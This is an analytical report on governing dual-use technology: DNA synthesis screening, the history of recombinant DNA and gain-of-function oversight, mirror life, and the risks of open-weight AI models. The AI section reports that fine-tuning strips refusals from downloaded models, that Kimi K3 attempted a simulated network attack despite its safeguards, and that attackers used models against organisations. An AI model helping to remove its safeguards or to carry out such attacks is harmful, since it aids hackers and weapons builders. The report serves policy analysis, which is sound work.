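NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. The National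 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the systems and suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The screening requirement does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. Their suppliers may screen them but do not have to. A Senate bill described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* would make every gene synthesis provider screen orders and customers. The House has a similar bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two early in its next term.

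Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. In August 2026, ministers were considering a law to require screening, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Union has no general screening requirement in force either. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but it will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

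American rules could still influence suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers, even without a treaty. This would probably work best on large exporters and much less well on small companies that sell only in their own country.

Experts see other gaps too. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the new American policy but thinks a determined buyer might get around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for its new duties. AI can also help design dangerous sequences that look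 unlike anything in the databases.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers would be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

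A rough calculation shows why this last goal matters. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen and each of those catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72 per cent chance of being caught on the first order. The chance falls close to zero if the attacker knows which suppliers do not screen. Certification makes it harder to keep that information from attackers, because honest researchers need a list of approved suppliers, and the list also suggests which suppliers are not approved.

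There is no publicly known attack with purchased synthetic DNA. Screening may have deterred some people, but few people may have seriously tried, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that screening works.

### The conditions that decided each case

Restriction is easiest to maintain when users need something scarce and inspectors can find it. These conditions can change. For example, a benchtop DNA synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier, which makes screening harder. Designing the machine to require authorisation for each job restores some of the control.

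| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical scarcity** | High, because bomb material needs large plants | None, because it is software | Moderate, because it needs special equipment that is becoming more common |
| **Number of suppliers** | Few | Anyone with a copy | Many companies, plus laboratories with their own machines |
| **Ease of copying** | Designs are easy to copy, but material is not | Free and exact | Sequences are easy to copy, but making DNA takes equipment |
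| **Verifiability** | Good for declared material, weaker for secret sites | Almost none | Possible through test orders and records, but weaker for suppliers outside the rules |
| **Burden on legitimate users** | Heavy, but on relatively few operators | Heavy, because foreign customers got weaker security | Light for most orders, heavier for flagged ones |
| **Result** | Nine nuclear states | Determined users evaded the controls, and the US relaxed them in 2000 | Unproven, with compulsory screening still limited |

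## How well has shared oversight of risky research worked?

Governments or suppliers ran most of the restrictions on bombs, encryption and DNA orders. In biology, scientists, advisory boards and local residents have also tried to control dangerous research. They have paused it several times, but it is hard to tell whether the pauses prevented any harm.

### The scientists' pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Part of the plan was to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about it and telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted colleagues and then postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes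 of Health in 1975, so he is well informed but not neutral.

By 1973 researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg, working under the National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The request had no legal force and nobody had yet been harmed, but Sundaram writes that scientists complied, as far as anyone can tell.

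Biologists probably found it easier to pause some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 than later generations would. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, their leaders knew one another, and many depended on NIH funding. The pause also had an end in sight, because Paul Berg's committee had called for an international meeting early the next year.

A smaller agreement from the same period went less well. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, had made hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous. In 1971 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, complained to Lewis that he had not shared samples with Watson's laboratory, and listed ways he could force Lewis to share them. Lewis replied that he was reluctant to do so unless recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and agreed to take precautions, but he sent Watson's laboratory samples the next month. NIH eventually adopted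 Lewis's idea of a signed agreement, but Fredrickson reports that a number of recipients did not keep to it.

### The Asilomar rules

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of containment.

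| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Small risks that scientists can assess accurately | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| **Low** | New combinations that seem unlikely to make an organism much more harmful | Also no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, limited entry, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| **Moderate** | Work that could well produce something able to cause disease or ecological damage | Also gloves, low air pressure so that air flows into the room, weakened host organisms |
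| **High** | Possibly severe disease or ecological damage | Also air locks, showers, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

The most original idea was to do the experiments in weakened host bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would probably cause no harm. The participants thought the rules should be strictest at the start and loosen as knowledge improved. They also agreed to keep deferring some work, including experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and with genes for toxins.

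The organisers wrote the final statement overnight and put it to a show of hands. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, who had signed Berg's letter calling for a pause the year before. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. This made the scientists' agreement a condition of funding, which Berg's letter had never been.

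Fear of outside control probably helped the scientists agree. The evening before the vote, a law professor told them about legal liability and suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their research. Fredrickson says this made them more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

### What Asilomar missed

Berg made the final guest list. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries, and nearly all were leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the end. There were also a few lawyers and, by Sundaram's count, one bioethicist. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter that decisions like these needed public participation, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

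The meeting also had too few people who understood epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked the panel presenting one set of proposals how many of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted that probably none of them had enough experience. One of their main fears was that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* might become dangerous. A 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that this was not a serious hazard, but NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. The narrow guest list may therefore have made the rules too strict, whereas critics of self-regulation usually expect it to make rules too lax.

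The organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. Sundaram quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who complained that the conference treated recombinant DNA as a technical problem with a technical solution and excluded larger questions about its purpose and abuse. At the end of the conference, a spokesman for the Soviet delegation said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The omission of warfare looks especially bad in hindsight, because the Soviet government was then building up a huge secret biological weapons programme, which went on to use genetic engineering. Containment rules for careful scientists could do nothing to stop that programme.

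Ordinary laboratories did not always comply either. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, announced that it had cloned the gene for rat insulin. The team did not mention that it had earlier used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and the public learned of the breach months later.

None of the disasters the scientists feared in 1975 had happened by the time Fredrickson wrote, 15 years later. He argues that this should not count in the conference's favour, since nobody there could have foreseen it. Another reason to ignore it is that the experiments might have been just as harmless without the rules.

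### The Cambridge review board

NIH turned the Asilomar containment levels into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and named the physical containment levels P1 to P4. The *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* covered only research that NIH supported. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which some of its biologists opposed. The city council held two crowded hearings that summer. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council then voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, and set up a review board to advise it.

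The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members. He rejected the two obvious plans for reasons recorded in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). If he appointed supporters, opponents and a few neutral people, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. If he appointed experts, it would be hard to find any without fixed views, because scientists were divided. He also saw a problem with letting people who had a stake in the experiments control them.

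Sullivan therefore picked residents from different neighbourhoods and backgrounds, including a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital, a community organiser and a former city councillor. Alongside these laypeople, the board had a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor and the city's health commissioner.

The members received the NIH guidelines and a lot of material from both sides. They could hire scientific consultants with the manager's approval, ask for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT, and answer questions from other residents. They advised the health commissioner, and the elected council made the final decision.

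In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. The most important one, described in Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper, would require all P3 experiments to use an especially weakened type of *E. coli*. The board had borrowed the idea from a study at the University of Michigan. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the requirement was strict enough for P4 work and doubted that any other NIH-funded site had it. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, who by then chaired the board, replied that it added another safeguard without much trouble for researchers.

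The council adopted the proposals unanimously in February, after Mayor Alfred Vellucci failed to get a complete ban. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council also created a five-member committee to oversee all such experiments in the city. One councillor, Barbara Ackerman, argued that a ban would not have worked, because scientists would do the research "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Dahl (1977) reports in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that by December three former members of the review board were advising the new committee on how to monitor laboratories.

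Cambridge is good evidence that non-specialists can learn enough to make a sensible decision about difficult science. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board for educating itself and for its "sober judgement", which is rare from someone on the losing side. Meselson was impressed too. The delay of about seven months also did fairly little harm, because Harvard's P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June anyway, although MIT already had some waiting. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the local rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

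But this is only one board, in a city full of scientists who could explain the issues. And no one can tell whether its extra rule prevented an accident, since other places without the rule had no disaster either.

### Bird flu and the limits of late review

In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. NIH had helped fund both. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it.

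The US government had an outside panel for such questions, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but it first examined the studies after the researchers had finished the experiments and submitted the papers to journals. In December 2011 it advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals delayed publication. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in similar experiments, and the pause lasted a year.

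The board changed its mind in March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing new evidence about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's, and both appeared within a few months. The original advice had been hard to carry out, partly because nobody had a workable system for giving the withheld details only to researchers who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the organisers had tilted the March meeting towards publication.

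The board delayed two papers by several months but kept nothing secret in the end. It met too late to prevent the main hazard, because the viruses already existed and one could have escaped from a laboratory whether or not anyone published the method. Funders and local biosafety committees had a chance to ask questions earlier and let the work go ahead.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson blames the funders' conflict of interest. In *The Fauci factor*, he points out that three NIH leaders defended the research in *The Washington Post* in December 2011, before the papers came out. He says this discouraged other virologists from criticising it, and that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand. Anthony Fauci, one of the three, argued that a flu pandemic was more likely to start in nature and that the research would help the world prepare. He also accepted that its supporters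 had to answer public concerns, even if this delayed useful experiments.

Wain-Hobson replies that a coronavirus caused the next pandemic, which bird flu research did nothing to predict. That is weak evidence, because we can learn little from one coronavirus pandemic about how useful flu research would be in a flu pandemic. His complaint about NIH is stronger, because an agency that funds a project and then defends it in a newspaper is badly placed to oversee an impartial review of it. But he campaigns against this kind of research, and his account of how other virologists felt is hard to check.

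### From a funding pause to a ban

Accidents prompted the next pause. In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. About three years after the bird flu dispute began, it also commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits.

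NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had set up a special review for work that could create pandemic pathogens. The department later approved new bird flu projects by both of the original teams, but it did not announce the decisions or name the reviewers. The public learned of the approvals from a 2019 news report in *Science*. Several kinds of experts took part in the review, but outsiders could not tell whether they had done it well.

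A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that Trump implied such research could have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin remains disputed.

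The White House missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late. Scientists therefore spent almost 15 months under a pause, with no settled rule on what would be allowed afterwards.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that might fall into these categories needs a series of reviews:

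1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could qualify.
2. If it could, a panel at the researcher's institution helps to assess the risks and benefits and to plan safeguards.
3. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

If a funded project unexpectedly crosses the risk threshold, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The national body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which should make it less secretive than the 2017 system.

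Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on what the research could lead to. This makes it harder to avoid review by choosing an unlisted organism, but it also leaves more to judgement, especially that of the researcher who wants the grant. The national body may check up to 25 per cent of the "no" answers each year. The rest depend on the institution's certification and the funding agency's own reading of the proposal.

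Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy has a gap because it binds only institutions that receive federal money. It only encourages other institutions to follow similar procedures, and it says that stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. Purely computational work is also mostly exempt, even if it involves designing new biological agents.

Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. In the meantime, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects on hold. It is too early to judge which research the new reviews will stop.

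### Mirror life

Scientists acted much earlier on mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or right-handed form, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet, and researchers expect it would take at least a decade.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that people, animals and plants might have little immunity to mirror bacteria, because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other natural predators might not attack the bacteria either. The group said nobody should create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. It did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

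Some of the scientists who warned about mirror organisms had their own research at stake. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Scientists discussed the warning in February 2025 at a meeting to mark Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, and again that June at a conference at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. The US policy of July 2026 then included mirror organisms in a footnote to its funding ban. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson calls their inclusion excellent and in line with what many of the signatories wanted.

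The response to mirror bacteria is probably the best recent example of scientists noticing a hazard before anyone could create it. A US funding ban followed within 20 months. But this was an easy test, because few people had to give up anything valuable. Bird flu researchers had laboratories, grants and careers at stake, and they were much less united. The ban also doesn't cover private money or other countries, and it would take only one laboratory to make a mirror bacterium.

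### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied this last problem in their paper on the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten research groups can each release a dangerous result, and releasing it would do more harm than good. They are all well-meaning, and each has only a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is:

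*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40*

Restraint by most groups cannot make up for one group going ahead. If ten groups each independently have a 95 per cent chance of holding back, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. With 50 groups, the chance is 92 per cent.

This is an argument against distributed oversight only when each group can act alone. If all ten groups had to agree before any could act, they would all have to make the same mistake. If their errors were independent, the chance of that would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Real groups share training and evidence, so the true figure would be far higher. If they always made the same mistakes, it would be 5 per cent, the same as for a single group.

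A shared veto can also block safe and useful results, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recognise. If each of ten groups has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to such a result, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Majority voting is a compromise. If the groups' errors are independent, the chance that at least six of the ten make the same mistake is about three in a million, whether the mistake is blocking a safe result or allowing a harmful one.

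"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests ways, short of a formal vote, to reduce the danger of one group acting alone on a mistaken judgement. Groups can talk before anyone acts, and someone who finds that nobody else has gone ahead can treat this as a reason to doubt their own judgement. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did roughly the opposite in 1939, when it published its neutron measurements even though other physicists were willing to wait.

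The American reviews of 2026 work like a series of vetoes, but other countries make their own decisions. If a bad project had to pass four independent reviews in a country, and each review wrongly approved such projects 30 per cent of the time, all four would approve it in 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent, of cases. If ten countries with this system each considered such a project, the chance that at least one allowed it would be about 8 per cent. But if one of the ten had only a single review, the chance would rise to about 35 per cent. In this example, improving the weakest country's system would help more than adding a fifth review everywhere else.

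### Do biosafety committees and public panels work?

Most American researchers encounter shared oversight through an institutional biosafety committee, the local body that reviews work with genetically modified organisms. These committees have existed for about 50 years, but there seems to be no systematic count of how often they change or refuse a project, and no good study of whether institutions with stricter committees have fewer accidents.

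Most of the available evidence comes from failures. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, asked hundreds of committees for their meeting minutes. Many did not provide usable ones, and some had hardly met. In 2007 the group used a public records request to show that Texas A&M University had not reported a worker's 2006 infection with *Brucella*, a dangerous bacterium. Federal officials suspended the university's research on such agents, and it later paid a $1 million fine. The group was looking for scandals, so its findings are weak evidence about the average committee, but they show that outsiders can catch what insiders miss or hide if they can see the records.

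Current rules require institutions to tell NIH about significant problems within 30 days, and about some exposures immediately. The public can get these reports only through a freedom of information request. Posting incident reports and minutes online, as proposed, would make committees easier to study as well as to criticise. But the raw numbers could mislead, because an institution that reports more accidents may simply be more honest.

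Counting disasters would not settle the question either. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a serious escape. The chance of no escapes over ten years would be 37 per cent. If better committees halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61 per cent. A decade without escapes would therefore be weak evidence that the committees worked. Researchers could learn more by sending the same invented proposals to many committees and comparing the answers, much as they tested DNA screening systems with a common set of sequences.

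There is even less evidence on public deliberation. The standard example is Cambridge's citizens' board, but there was no controlled comparison with a similar city that lacked one. Most public involvement since then has been consultation. Before drafting its new biosafety policy, for instance, NIH gathered views through six regional listening sessions, smaller meetings around the country and individual online comments, but it wrote the rules itself.

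The two sets of American rules also differ on whether outsiders must take part in reviews. Biosafety committees must include members from the surrounding community. The panels that review possible gain-of-function research need at least five members with scientific expertise, but the government only encourages institutions to add a local resident.

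## What open-weight AI models change

A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them, whereas a biosafety committee can revisit an experiment it has approved. Any review before release therefore has to consider everything people might do with the model afterwards.

### Why general-purpose models are a hard case

A company that makes DNA can refuse to supply part of the smallpox virus and still fill its other orders. Withholding only the dangerous abilities of a general-purpose AI model is much harder. Developers train the model on a huge amount of text and code, and the knowledge that helps a medical student understand how a virus spreads can also help someone spread one deliberately. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data partly works, but anyone who downloads the model gets all the abilities that remain.

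Copying an open-weight model's weights costs almost nothing, as was true of encryption software in the 1990s. But encryption has one function, which turned out to be mostly protective. A general-purpose model can find a flaw in a hospital's software for the hospital to fix or for a ransomware gang to exploit.

Most safeguards against a closed model's dangerous abilities, such as monitoring use and banning accounts, operate outside the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, points out that these measures require control over access to the model, so a downloaded copy lacks them.

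A downloaded model still tends to refuse harmful requests, because its developers trained it to. But this training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and fine-tuning can weaken or remove the refusals. AISI says this is often easy. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version that no longer refuses.

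So testers need to know what an open model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards, as well as whether it refuses dangerous requests. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. It found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open models, but added that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

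Hardware still limits who can use the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China. Even at one byte per parameter, the model would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent machines or use a company that runs the model, and providers of either service can refuse customers. But there are many such providers, and a well-funded attacker can buy the machines.

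### How far behind are open models?

Researchers often measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of a leading open model and that of an earlier closed model that performed about as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. Other estimates are similar.

| Source and date | What they compared | Lag |
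|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, December 2025, using outside data | Capabilities overall | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities overall | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's cyber skills | About 4 months |

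AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge and others for someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps without help. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on these simulations, nearly seven months after Opus 4.5's release. AISI has fewer of them and treats them as weaker evidence.

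Open models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Within a day of its release on 16 July 2026, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model. It did much worse than the leading American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to turn 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, compared with 76 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails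 frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained the most serious kind of control in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

UK AISI and CAISI also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

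Someone with their own copy of a model that succeeds one time in ten can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten succeeded. A real network might be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A competent security team would probably notice after a few noisy failures.

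Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than at coding because of how Moonshot trained it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distillation, which here means training its model on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain the gap, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, which would leave few such answers to copy. This explanation is a guess based on an allegation, but if it is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

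The next Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, may have caught up on at least one kind of task. In August Z.AI announced that it had scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. These are the company's own results, and the two American models still did better on a test of turning flaws into attacks.

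Safeguards have not improved as fast as capabilities. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the evaluation. CAISI reported a milder finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some.

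### What a few months are worth

The lag gives defenders a head start if they can use the best closed models first. Four months is long enough to write and distribute most software fixes, though many organisations will not have installed them by then.

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not know whether open developers will repeat the jump. It therefore warns against using its estimated four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open models to predict that open models will reach the same level between August and November.

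AISI's July figures cover only hacking, so they do not show how far open models lag behind closed ones on dangerous biology. A lag of a few months would also help defenders less in biology than in hacking.

### A trial with novices in the laboratory

In December 2025 AISI reported that AI models did better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. This does not show whether they help a beginner do the physical lab work, which Danzig's remark about the "hands-on feel" of growing bacteria suggests is a separate skill.

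Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the core set of tasks. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent succeeded (about four of 77 people), compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group (about five of 76).

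The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not quickly give ordinary people a virologist's skills, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. If AI had doubled the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial of this size would usually have missed it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

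The models in the trial are also out of date. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so people can now download a model that is probably better than the ones the novices used. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, whom AI might help more.

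### Who has misused models, and who has used them for defence?

Hackers have used both open-weight and closed models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In August, researchers at another company, Dream, found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Anthropic has also banned accounts on Claude, a closed model, over possible biological weapons work.

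Comparing open and closed models by counting cases would be a mistake. Anthropic found those accounts because it could see how people used Claude. If the same people had run an open model on their own computers, there might be no record. Better monitoring makes closed models look worse in a count, even though it may make them safer.

Defenders have benefited from open models too. After closed models blocked its requests, Hugging Face used an open model, identified by Axios as GLM-5.2, to investigate its July break-in. This is a strong example because Hugging Face was a real victim that needed help at short notice. But it does not show that everyone must be able to download such a model. A closed developer could have given a verified security team a less restricted version, though this would have required an arrangement made in advance or a very fast reply.

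Z.AI claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux operating system. It offers to scan open-source projects for their developers. AISI, which takes the risks of open-weight models seriously, lists other benefits. Users can keep their data private, a provider cannot change or withdraw the model they depend on, and some safety research is possible only with access to the weights.

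### Marginal risk

Textbooks, search engines and older models already help people with harmful projects, so a new model rarely creates an entirely new danger, and it would be unfair to blame its release for everything its users do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, argues for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools.

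*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argued that anyone warning of a threat should describe it precisely, say how large the risk already was and what defences existed, and then show how much risk an open model added, known as its marginal risk. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, the paper found that the research was not good enough to do this. This was a useful correction when people called a model's answer dangerous even though a library book contained the same information. Open models have become much more capable since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats marginal risk as an important question about releasing them.

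Each open release can raise the baseline against which the next one is judged. Suppose a determined amateur has a 1 per cent chance of completing some very harmful project with the tools available today, and each new open model multiplies that chance by 1.15. A regulator who approves any release that raises the risk by less than a fifth would approve every one of them, even as the total risk kept growing.

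| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Increase over the last model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1st** | 1.0 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 15 per cent | 1.2 times |
| **5th** | 1.7 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 15 per cent | 2 times |
| **10th** | 3.5 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 15 per cent | 4 times |
| **15th** | 7.1 per cent | 8.1 per cent | 15 per cent | 8 times |
| **20th** | 14.2 per cent | 16.4 per cent | 15 per cent | 16 times |

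These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. After 20 releases, the amateur's chance of success is 16 times what it was at the start, even though no single release looks reckless. Measuring every release against a fixed starting point, or setting a ceiling on total risk, would reveal the problem.

Benefits can also accumulate, even if each model is only slightly more useful than the last, so a regulator who counts the total harm should also count the total good. Defences may improve too. If they cut the amateur's chance by 13 per cent between releases, that chance would stay at about 1 per cent. Improvement at that rate seems possible for software but much less likely for pathogens.

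Marginal risk remains a reasonable test for a single developer. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model next month, withholding a model delays the risk by about a month. But all 20 developers in the example could truthfully make this argument, and their releases together would still produce the larger risk. A government whose rules cover every developer cannot rely on the same argument, because it is deciding on the whole sequence of releases.

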